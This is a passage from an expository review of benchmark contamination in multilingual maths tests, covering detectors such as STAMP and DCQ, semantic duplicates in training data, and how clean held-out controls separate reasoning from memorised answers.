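Unfamiliar spelling may itself also make the puzzles harder. In a trial with 172 people and six fairly easy problems, those who received a disguised version scored 5.7 points lower than those who received the original. Reasoning models scored 5.8 points lower on the disguised versions of the same problems. The unfamiliar spelling could therefore explain these models' lower scores on these problems without any memorisation.

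The results also varied a lot between versions of the same problem written with different letters. GPT-5's score falls to 29% if only the version it did worst on is counted for each question. A model that had fully worked out the grammar should be able to apply it whatever the letters, so GPT-5's method must depend partly on how the text looks.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a complementary test for similar puzzles. The researchers delete some of the examples, rather than disguising the text, and record which questions can no longer be worked out from what remains. If a model still answers those questions correctly, the answer must have come from prior knowledge, memory or a lucky guess.

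### Answers that don't follow from the working

A model's written working might seem to show directly whether it calculated an answer. If the working on the 17-egg problem reaches ten eggs at $2 each but the final answer is $18 instead of $20, the answer did not come from that working.

Ovalle and colleagues checked whether models' working supported their answers to Global MMLU questions in seven subjects that mostly test factual knowledge. When the final answer was correct, the working failed to support it in 0.6% to 2.7% of responses in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian, depending on the model and language, and in 6.3% to 8.9% of responses in Korean. The rates were much higher for wrong answers, ranging from 3.4% to 28.1% across all six languages. Most correct answers therefore came with working that supported them, and mismatches were more often a sign that the model had trouble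 with the question than that it had memorised the answer.

The Korean figures may partly reflect translation. A program translated the responses into English before the judging model assessed them, and the team checked only 30 of these translations by hand, all from Spanish. The judging model also made mistakes. In one published example, the working rejects option A (Africa has the lowest economic growth) and favours option D (its growth is steady), but the judging model classified the working as supporting A.

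Working that does support the answer doesn't prove that the model calculated it either, since the model could recall 18 and then write steps that lead to it. A model can also calculate one answer and give another. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had deliberately wrong answers. The models first learned to add, and gave the correct sums even for the examples with wrong answers. With more training, they memorised the wrong answers.

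When the researchers read the model's internal state one layer before the end, they recovered the correct first digit of the sum for about half of these examples and the memorised digit for about 10%. In the final layer, the memorised digit had replaced the correct one almost every time. In a second task, which required combining two facts about fictional people, removing the intermediate result from the model's internal state also made the model worse at recalling memorised answers, so its recall partly depended on the reasoning process.

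These models were tiny and each learned only one task, so large language models may behave differently. But the experiment shows that recall and calculation can happen together. A model that answers 18 to the 17-egg problem may have calculated 20 and then replaced it with the memorised answer.

### Memorised methods

Changing the numbers in a question can rule out a memorised answer, but not a memorised method. A model that has memorised the steps of the duck problem could solve it for any number of eggs, in every language it reads well, without being able to work out those steps itself. This still counts as reasoning under the definition used here, because the answer changes with the content, but it is a much more limited ability than most people mean when they say a model can reason.

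Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that models could memorise their templates in this way. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports a possible case, in which some models solved altered maths problems with exactly the same steps as the originals. The researchers suspect that the training data contained very similar problems built from templates. The evidence is weak, because a person who understood both problems might use the same steps too.

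A better test would change the steps needed to solve the problem. Suppose a neighbour also gives Janet six eggs a day to sell. She now has 15 eggs for the market and takes in $30, but a model that follows the old method will still answer $18. *MGSM-Pro* only adds an irrelevant sentence to problems with new numbers. This lowered the average score across the nine languages by another 0.8 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by 4.5 points for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The stronger model can evidently ignore a distraction, but the original method still worked, so the result doesn't show whether either model could find a new method in Swahili or Twi.

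## Can contamination detectors replace a clean control?

Writing new maths problems and translating them into a dozen languages is slow and expensive. An evaluator could avoid this work by showing that a model had never seen MGSM in any language, because its matching answers could then not come from memorised test items. Researchers have built several kinds of detector that look for signs that a model has seen a test.

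### How the detectors work

The simplest method is *text overlap*, in which a program searches the training data for runs of words, typically 13 words long, that also occur in the test. This requires access to the training data, which for most commercial models only the developer has. The search also depends on exact wording, so a program looking for the German duck problem would not find the English one.

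*Token likelihood* methods examine the model instead of its training data. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than other text, so unusually good predictions suggest that a test was in the training data. The effect is faint if the text appeared there only once. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, continued the training of a small model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four tests, each once. Five likelihood methods, including Min-K%++, then did no better than chance at detecting them.

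Part of the problem is that some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not a model has seen them. Rastogi and colleagues designed STAMP to remove this difference. The creator of a test has a language model rewrite every item several times, giving each version a different watermark, which is a slight statistical preference for certain words. The creator then publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, anyone with the private versions can compare a model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text:

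difference for one item = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

Here *n* is the number of items, and a strongly negative *t* is evidence that the model trained on the published version. STAMP detected training on all four tests in the experiment, with p-values below 0.001, and did not flag unseen items from the same tests.

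STAMP still worked well with 600 items, where p was about 0.001, or a *t* of roughly −3.1. MGSM has only 250 items, so an effect of the same size would give a *t* of about −2.0. That is close enough to the usual threshold of −1.65 that the test would miss a fair number of real leaks.

STAMP also needs the model's probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. A *recognition quiz* needs only the model's answers. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) introduced one such quiz, the DCQ, in which the model has to pick the item that comes from a named test. The options are the original item, three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". If the model regularly prefers originals such as "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to copies such as "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs per day", it has probably seen the exact text. Because models favour certain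 answer letters, a preliminary quiz offers only altered copies to find the positions the model tends to avoid. The real quiz puts the originals in those positions.

### A 2026 audit of multilingual tests

In October 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India published STAMP and DCQ results for seven open models. They ran STAMP separately on each model-language pair and flagged the pair as contaminated if p was below 0.05. The table shows most of their results.

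| Test | Year of release | Model-language pairs flagged by STAMP | Average recognition in DCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 2019 | 67.9% (19 of 28) | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 45.5% (35 of 77) | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | 2024 | 21.0% (26 of 124) | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | 2025 | 4.3% (3 of 69) | 14.7% |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 1.7% (5 of 292) | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 2021 | 1.2% (15 of 1,252) | Not tested |
| INCLUDE | 2024 | 1.0% (3 of 308) | 18.8% |

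PAWS-X and MGSM have the highest figures on both measures, which is fairly good evidence that they leaked. The team concludes that a test's age and prominence strongly predict contamination.

The low figures are much harder to interpret. Four of the seven models came out before Global MMLU or in the same month, so they had little or no opportunity to train on its translations. We can therefore infer little about current models from the 1.7%. The English questions that Global MMLU translates had been public since 2020, and a model could have memorised those without seeing the translations.

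The STAMP figures for several tests are also too low. With a threshold of 0.05, a calibrated test flags about 5% of pairs even if nothing has leaked. For FLORES, that would be about 63 of the 1,252 pairs, but STAMP flagged only 15. Something must have made the original items look less familiar to the models than the rewritten ones.

The likely cause is the way the team had to use STAMP. The tests were already public, so the team could not release watermarked versions first. It instead compared the original items with nine paraphrases of each by Qwen 3.5, a large Chinese model. Rastogi and colleagues describe STAMP as "inapplicable to already published content" and warn against this kind of comparison because models tend to favour text written by language models over text written by people. A model that had memorised an original item might still predict Qwen's paraphrases more easily, which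 would hide the contamination. In a language that Qwen writes badly, clumsy paraphrases could instead make an original item look memorised when it was not.

IndicParam provides a rough check on false alarms. It came out in November 2025, after six of the seven models, and all three flagged pairs involve models among those six. Unless the questions were already online in some other form, those three flags must be false alarms.

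The results for FLORES also conflict with earlier work. Previous studies flagged all seven models they tested as contaminated with it. Only one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, was also in the new audit, where STAMP flagged it in 3 of 204 languages. Tan and colleagues used the same model as their uncontaminated comparison for Bloomz. An evaluator could therefore cite published work to call Llama-3.1-8B either clean or contaminated.

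A model that recognises nothing should score below 20% on the DCQ, because the quiz puts the original item in positions that the model tends to avoid. Phi-4, for example, averaged 2.3% on AfriMGSM. Uppadhyay and colleagues treat 20% as the chance level because the quiz has five options. An average of 17.5% on Global MMLU could still include some real recognition, although taking each model's best result over several positions raises the figure.

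The name of the test also affects recognition. The English parts of MGSM and AfriMGSM both contain problems from GSM8K, so the team gave the models the same 100 problems under each name. Recognition changed by one percentage point for Aya Expanse 8B and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B. Because the problems were the same, contamination can't explain any of that difference.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

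STAMP and DCQ test whether a model prefers the published wording of a problem to a paraphrase. A model that answers the Swahili duck problem from its memory of the English one should show no such preference in Swahili, so both methods would find nothing. Likewise, in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, training on Arabic raised English scores, but the token-likelihood detector stayed below chance.

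The audit's results fit this concern. On MGSM, recognition averaged 44.0% for the English items and 29.6% for the other languages. On AfriMGSM, the figures were 45.7% and 15.3%. The models may have seen mostly the English versions. If so, translated contamination could raise scores in the other languages.

An invented example shows how little a negative result can be worth. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model memorised a test. A detector flags 60% of models that memorised the wording being checked, and 5% of clean ones. If it doesn't flag this model, the chance of contamination falls to:

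(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 30%

Now suppose the only possible leak was in English and the evaluator checks the Swahili wording. The detector will flag 5% of models whether or not they are contaminated, so a negative result leaves the chance of contamination at 50%.

The detectors are also less reliable in languages with little training text. DCQ uses GPT-4.1 to replace words with synonyms, but GPT-4.1 changed as little as 5.8% of the text in Amharic, compared with 48.1% in the English part of Global MMLU. If the altered copies are almost identical to the original, even a model that has memorised the item will have difficulty picking out the original. Eight of the 85 sets of questions in the audit had this problem. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that a low-resource language could therefore look less contaminated only because the detector works badly in it.

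### Duplicates in meaning

A training example can give away a test item without sharing its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this *soft contamination* in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve that example is enough to solve the test item. Semantic duplicates include translations, paraphrases and more general versions of the same problem.

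The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish what they train it on. They covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the closest matches to each test item, and had Gemini models judge whether these were duplicates. The Gemini models identified at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the programming competition site CodeForces.

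The Olmo team had already filtered its data for test items. Spiesberger and colleagues applied that filter and several others, including those OpenAI and Anthropic have described, to the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9%. Together they removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The Olmo team's filtering had even missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The team has since fixed this error.

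Only 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 1.0% of a sample of the MBPP duplicates were in another natural language, or about 30 pairs altogether. In one case, the test task is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and the training data contains the same task with instructions in Chinese. The share could be much higher for MGSM, because its translations are all public, and for models trained on more languages than Olmo 3, whose data is mostly English. Still, these figures are not evidence that translated leaks are common.

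The team also tested how such duplicates affect scores. They split each test in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of only one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, the duplicates kept the logic of each case but told a new story.

| Training material | Accuracy before | Items with duplicates | Other half of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
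| MuSR, same logic in a new story | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, duplicates in meaning | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose just as much on mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data as on those that did. An evaluator therefore can't repair a leaked test by deleting the items a detector flags, because scores on the remaining items may also be inflated. The effect varied between tests, though, and semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy on ZebraLogic.

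The MuSR result doesn't look like memorisation, since the model had no answers to memorise for the other half. The model probably learned a method for this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because accuracy on another detective test, True Detective, didn't improve. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 started at only 28% on True Detective, close to guessing. The quality of the solutions also mattered, since accuracy on MuSR reached only about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead of Claude.

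In a more realistic experiment, the team mixed four duplicates of each item into 10,000 ordinary training examples, a rate they estimated from MBPP. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the clean model getting worse during training. The rate may also be too high for a test like MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. None of these experiments used translated duplicates, so the size of the effect across languages is unknown.

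### Filtering before translation

Developers increasingly translate English web pages to get more training text in other languages. If a page contains a test question, translating it contaminates the training data with the translated question. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, made by translating about 155 million English documents.

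Leaked English questions are easiest to find before translation, while their wording still matches the test. Idahl and colleagues searched the English documents for runs of 8 to 13 words from common tests and flagged 34,969 documents, or about 0.02%. Many of these may share only a passage or a phrase with a test. But translating all of them into every language would produce about 1.26 million documents that an English text search could not find.

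The team removed the flagged documents only for an experiment. They trained one small English model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, and found no consistent difference between the two models' scores on five English tests. They considered the risk low and left the released corpus unfiltered. The experiment is reassuring about English scores, but it didn't test whether a question translated into Finnish raises scores in Finnish.

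The filter could also miss a test question copied onto dozens of websites, because it removed a document only if the matching words occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus, presumably to spare common phrases. Models are most likely to memorise these widely copied questions.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle much of this by searching their own training data, but few publish the results. In the review by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 87% of releases had no contamination test. The three that had one were Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, all open models. None of the eight closed releases gave the mix of languages in its training data.

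Some developers describe how they filter test items out of training data. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine such descriptions and found that nearly all the methods match exact text. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning but doesn't explain how it works.

A large developer could afford to search by meaning. Converting the 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3 data took about two days on eight H100 chips, so the full pretraining data would take roughly two days on 800. The conversion model handles many languages, so the same search could look for translations. It would still miss some duplicates, since the Gemini judge failed to detect about 30% of cases where the training problem was a more general version of a CodeForces problem.

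## What does a clean held-out control add?

Even if an evaluator can't rule out that a model was trained on MGSM, they can test the model on problems that could not have been in its training data. If the model does as well on this clean held-out control as on MGSM, it no longer matters much whether MGSM leaked.

### Why agreement cannot identify its cause

Suppose a model's English and German answers match on 225 of MGSM's 250 problems. The model may have worked out all 225 answers, or worked out 25 and remembered 200. Agreement is 90% in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish them. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* similarly notes that high agreement in its own diagnostic is consistent with recalled test items but can also come from quirks of the model or the prompt.

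A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how little a match is worth. Suppose an evaluator considers reasoning and shared memory equally likely. Reasoning predicts that the answers to an item will match 90% of the time, and shared memory predicts 85%. After one match, the probability of reasoning is:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 51%

More items would help if the two predictions were exact. With 225 matches out of 250, the probability of reasoning would rise to 94%. But nobody knows that memorisation would produce exactly 85% agreement. A model that had memorised a few more answers would also reach 90%, and then even a million items would leave the probability of reasoning at 50%.

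Adding languages doesn't help either if the model uses one stored answer for all of them. Each extra match is then about equally likely under both explanations, so the probability stays near 51%. An evaluator who counted matches in ten languages as ten separate pieces of evidence would wrongly get 64%.

Training a model on a fact in one language can let it answer questions about that fact in others. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) trained six open models on documents about films, music and sports events from 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' original training data. They trained each model on the documents in one language, then tested it with four-option questions in five languages. When a model answered correctly in the language of the documents, it also answered correctly in another language 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these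 answers were lucky guesses, but guessing alone would give only 25%.

### Comparing exposed and unseen items

The evaluator can learn much more by comparing items the model may have seen with matched unseen items in the same languages. Agreement should be about the same on both sets if the model is reasoning, but lower on the unseen set if it is relying on memory. The next table continues the illustration, assuming that a model relying on memory would reach only 60% agreement on unseen items.

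| Items | Agreement predicted by reasoning | Agreement predicted by memory | Probability of reasoning after one match | After nine matches in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly exposed | 90% | 85% | 51% | 53% |
| Unseen | 90% | 60% | 60% | 91% |

Ten unseen items are far more useful than ten exposed ones for distinguishing reasoning from memorisation. The evaluator should compare accuracy as well as agreement, because either can change without the other.

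| Accuracy on unseen items | Agreement on unseen items | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | The model's results don't depend on having seen the items, as reasoning predicts |
| Lower | Lower | Remembered answers raised both figures, unless the unseen items are harder or worse translated |
| Lower | Equally high | Exposure raised accuracy, but something other than stored answers keeps the languages in agreement, even on mistakes |
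| About the same | Lower | The model repeated more of its errors across languages on the exposed items, perhaps because it had memorised wrong answers |
| Higher | Higher | The unseen items are probably easier |

In the third result, accuracy falls on new problems but agreement stays high. Suppose a model's accuracy in both English and German is 95% on MGSM and 75% on new problems, while agreement is 92% on both sets. Correct matches can cover at most 75% of the new problems, so the model must give the same wrong answer in both languages on at least 17% of them. Stored answers to these problems can't explain the matches. A flawed calculation shared by both languages could explain them, or, in a multiple-choice test, a fixed answering habit. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would see no change between the two sets and conclude that exposure had made no difference.

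The fall in accuracy on held-out problems measures how much exposure helped, rather than how capable the model is. A model that falls from 99% to 92% has probably remembered some answers, but it still solves 92% of problems it has never seen.

### How many items does a control need?

If agreement is 90% on 250 exposed items and 70% on 250 unseen ones, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 250 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 250) = 0.035

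The fall of 20 percentage points is about 5.8 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. If agreement falls only five points, to 85%, the standard error is 2.9 points and the fall is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. That result would be consistent with anything from an 11-point fall to a one-point rise. A study of this size would miss a real five-point fall about three times in five.

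Translating the same 250 items into more languages doesn't fix this, because the versions of an item tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator needs more items, as the next table shows.

| Exposed items | Unseen items | Fall from 90% to 70% | Fall from 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 5.8 standard errors | 1.7 standard errors |
| 250 | 1,000 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.5 | 3.4 |

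Writing more unseen problems helps less once most of the error comes from the exposed set. Researchers could then enlarge that set by translating more of GSM8K.

### Writing new items to match old ones

A matched control takes a lot of work to build. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, 1,205 new English problems modelled on GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

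They checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, although such early models can solve few problems of this kind.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Since people found the new problems slightly easier, the drops may understate how much exposure had helped.

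Zhang and colleagues kept the GSM1k problems private at first but promised to publish them by June 2025, so the set is no longer a safe control for current models. A multilingual version would also need translations as good as those of the exposed set in every language.

### Using items that appeared after training

Evaluators can avoid writing new items by waiting for the world to produce them. Kocyigit and colleagues, who inserted sentences from a 2023 translation competition into training data, used the 2024 competition as their control. They had a copy of each model without the inserted sentences, so they could calculate how much exposure raised the score on each year's sentences and subtract one gain from the other:

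effect of exposure = gain on 2023 sentences − gain on 2024 sentences

Any extra difficulty in the 2024 sentences affects both copies, so it largely cancels out. When the model had seen each sentence with its translation, the average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the 2023 sentences than on the 2024 ones. This is a large, properly controlled multilingual effect, although it concerns translation quality rather than agreement. Before inserting anything, the team also found about 10% of its test examples already in the training data and removed them.

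An outsider testing a commercial model has no copy trained without the test material to compare it with, and may not know exactly when its training data ends. Guo and colleagues therefore used only films, songs and matches from at least six months after the model's stated cutoff. They also asked the model to summarise each item and discarded any whose summary suggested it was in the training data.

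Their questions test facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the final score of a baseball game. New competition problems would suit a test of reasoning better, but a recent problem may still repeat an old idea. Any such control also expires, because the next model may train on it.

### Private tests and tests written in each language

For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages and published only half of them. They based the public half on the most visited Wikipedia pages and the private half on the least visited, which made the private half harder. Eleven models averaged 24% on the public questions and 21% on the private ones. These models came out before the questions did, so the three-point gap reflects difficulty rather than leaked questions. A ten-point gap in a later model would be more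 reason to suspect a leak.

The team also measured consistency on the public half. Of the questions that the best models answered correctly in either the local language or English, they answered only 46% correctly in both. The same calculation on the private half would give the comparison needed here, at least for correct answers. A related measure, the gain in score from asking a question in the local language instead of English, averaged about 1.6 points on both halves.

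Questions kept off the web still reach the companies that run the models. Running *M-GATE* (2026), a private test in 30 languages, requires sending its items to model providers, some of which don't promise to exclude such inputs from training. The test reuses the same items, so exposure builds up over time. The grammar items don't reveal which sentences contain errors, which limits how much a model could gain from seeing them. They also differ between languages, so they can't be used to measure agreement across languages.

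Questions written separately in each language avoid translated English material, but often have no equivalent in the others. *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,055 reasoning questions collected from speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-pro, got 49% right. Only the 580 questions about culture and mathematics have English versions, because riddles and grammar puzzles rarely work in translation. On the mathematics questions, models scored about ten points higher in English on average, perhaps because they recalled the cultural facts involved more easily in English.

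MultiNRC can't serve as a matched control for an existing test because it includes only questions that at least three of five chosen models failed. This selection makes the set hard by design and puts those five models at a disadvantage against others. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that INCLUDE may test German on driving-licence questions and French on something else, which confounds language with difficulty.

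### Correcting for unequal difficulty

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a statistical method that can make an imperfectly matched control more useful, by comparing a model's results on two tests with other models' results on the same tests. It defines "contamination" as an inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar items, whatever the cause, rather than as the presence of test items in the training data.

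The evaluator first gives both tests to a group of reference models and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the original test from its score on the control. The estimated inflation is then:

inflation = actual score on the original test − score predicted from the control

In their example, a model gets 60% on the control. Based on other models' results, it should get 37% on the original test, which is harder, but it gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this, they repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled items and reference models.

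ConStat was tested on models deliberately trained on test items. With new items as the control, it detected 98.4% of the affected models, and its estimates correlated closely with the true inflation (r² = 0.94). With rephrased original items as the control instead, it detected 89.1%. Among released models not trained for the experiment, it estimated that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated by about eight points.

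For tests in several languages, the control should use new items rather than new translations of existing ones, because memorised answers could also raise the score on a new translation and hide the inflation. Evaluators could also apply the method to agreement instead of accuracy, which would account for how the two sets differ for models in general.

ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If all of them have memorised part of MGSM, ConStat will not count that much memorisation as inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write their new items, which may make the items easier for that model. Errors that affect every model equally matter less because the curve already accounts for them.

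### Withholding items at random

The cleanest design is to choose at random which items go into a model's training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with open models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, randomly assigning questions from several English tests to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The questions that appeared zero times are the control, and random assignment means that they differ from the others only by chance. Each model also has a counterpart trained on the same text without the inserted material.

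In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a single copy of the questions raised accuracy on three of the tests. The inserted questions mostly didn't help with the withheld ones, though accuracy on those rose slightly on two tests and fell on a third. Inserting paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't enable a model to answer the originals either, so memory in these models seems to depend heavily on wording.

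*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the published results for the largest pair of twin models and finds that they differ by 2.2 percentage points on questions neither had seen. It subtracts this difference before estimating the effect of exposure. The corrected effect grew with each increase in the number of copies, from one to 256, an order that chance would produce one time in 120.

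Random assignment also avoids a problem with deleting leaked items, the usual remedy for a leak, which is that the remaining items may be easier than the full test. Suppose a test has 150 easy items, of which a model can solve 90%, and 100 hard ones, of which it can solve 50%. Its true score is 74%. If all the hard items leak and the model memorises them, its score rises to 94%. Deleting them leaves only the easy items and a score of 90%, still 16 points too high.

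*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem in simulations with the Hubble models and proposes a correction. A developer deliberately inserts some test items into the training data at known rates and uses them to learn how a detector responds to memorised items. The correction then estimates, for each item, the probability *c* that it leaked and the probability *s* that the model would have solved it anyway.

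corrected score = average over all items of [c × s + (1 − c) × observed result]

Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate a simple detector. However, for items that appeared only once in training, the detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so light exposure would still be hard to correct for. Only a developer can use this method because it requires access to the training data.

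The authors argue that controls without random assignment, including ConStat's synthetic items, may differ from the original test in unmeasured ways. They have a good case, but their evidence and the Hubble models cover only English. A developer could insert randomly chosen English problems into multilingual training data, withhold the rest, and test the model on both sets in German and Swahili. This would directly measure how much a realistic leak raises accuracy and agreement in other languages.

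### What makes a control unclean

A problem that is new in one language can already exist in another. *HRM8K*, a Korean and English mathematics test introduced in *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025), includes problems collected from Korean sources and translated into English. The English wording is new, but a model may have seen the Korean originals. The team searched a large public collection of Korean web text and found 149 documents that matched the test's sources. *Understand, Solve and Translate* describes guaranteeing a completely clean test as "nearly impossible".

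Collecting problems from competitions around the world carries the same risk. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces such a collection and reports that a small Llama model gave some correct answers without showing its working. The authors suspect the model had seen those problems before. They kept the problems because they could not reliably identify the affected ones.

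Near-duplicates in meaning can also spoil a control. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, accuracy rose equally on both halves of the test, so comparing them would have suggested that exposure made no difference. The Hubble models showed almost no such spillover. One likely reason is that the MuSR training included worked solutions, from which a model can learn a method, whereas Hubble's inserted questions came only with answers.

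Training texts that only share a control's topic do little to compromise it. Training on the texts that most resembled MuSR items, but weren't duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%, compared with 66% before. A control can therefore include murder mysteries, as long as they don't repeat the logic of a known one.

The exposed and unseen sets should have translations of equal quality. If only the exposed set had corrections like those made to MGSM, a lower score on the unseen set could look like contamination, while correcting only the unseen set could hide a real effect of exposure. The same translators should therefore work on both sets, and the same script should score them.

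Testing both sets in English also helps show whether a lower German score on the unseen problems comes from harder problems or a bad translation. Harder problems should lower scores in both languages, whereas a bad German translation lowers only the German score. The check isn't perfect, because models may have memorised the English problems best. Peter and colleagues note that such uneven exposure could also widen the gap between English and other languages.

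For many languages, evaluators have no second test to use even as a rough control. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 36% of languages appear in only one dataset.

### How the model solves new items

If the control is clean and a model scores 95% on both the test and the control, with equally high agreement across languages, the model can solve new problems of this kind in these languages, and stored answers to the test can't explain its results. It may still rely on a memorised method for shopping problems, or translate everything into English first.

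Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models did equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k. The models may have learned to reason well enough that exposure to the test problems no longer mattered, or their developers may have removed those problems from the training data more carefully. They favour the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on GSM1k, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for just that model. Under either explanation, the models solved the new problems, but the scores don't show what steps they took.

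A control that resembles the original test also can't show how far an ability extends. Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA, a different mathematics test, to predict GSM8K scores, and Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than predicted. The gap could mean that Phi-2 had learned to solve only one style of problem, but they suspect that the test format explains it. Phi-2 had to choose an option immediately on MathQA but could write out its working on GSM8K.
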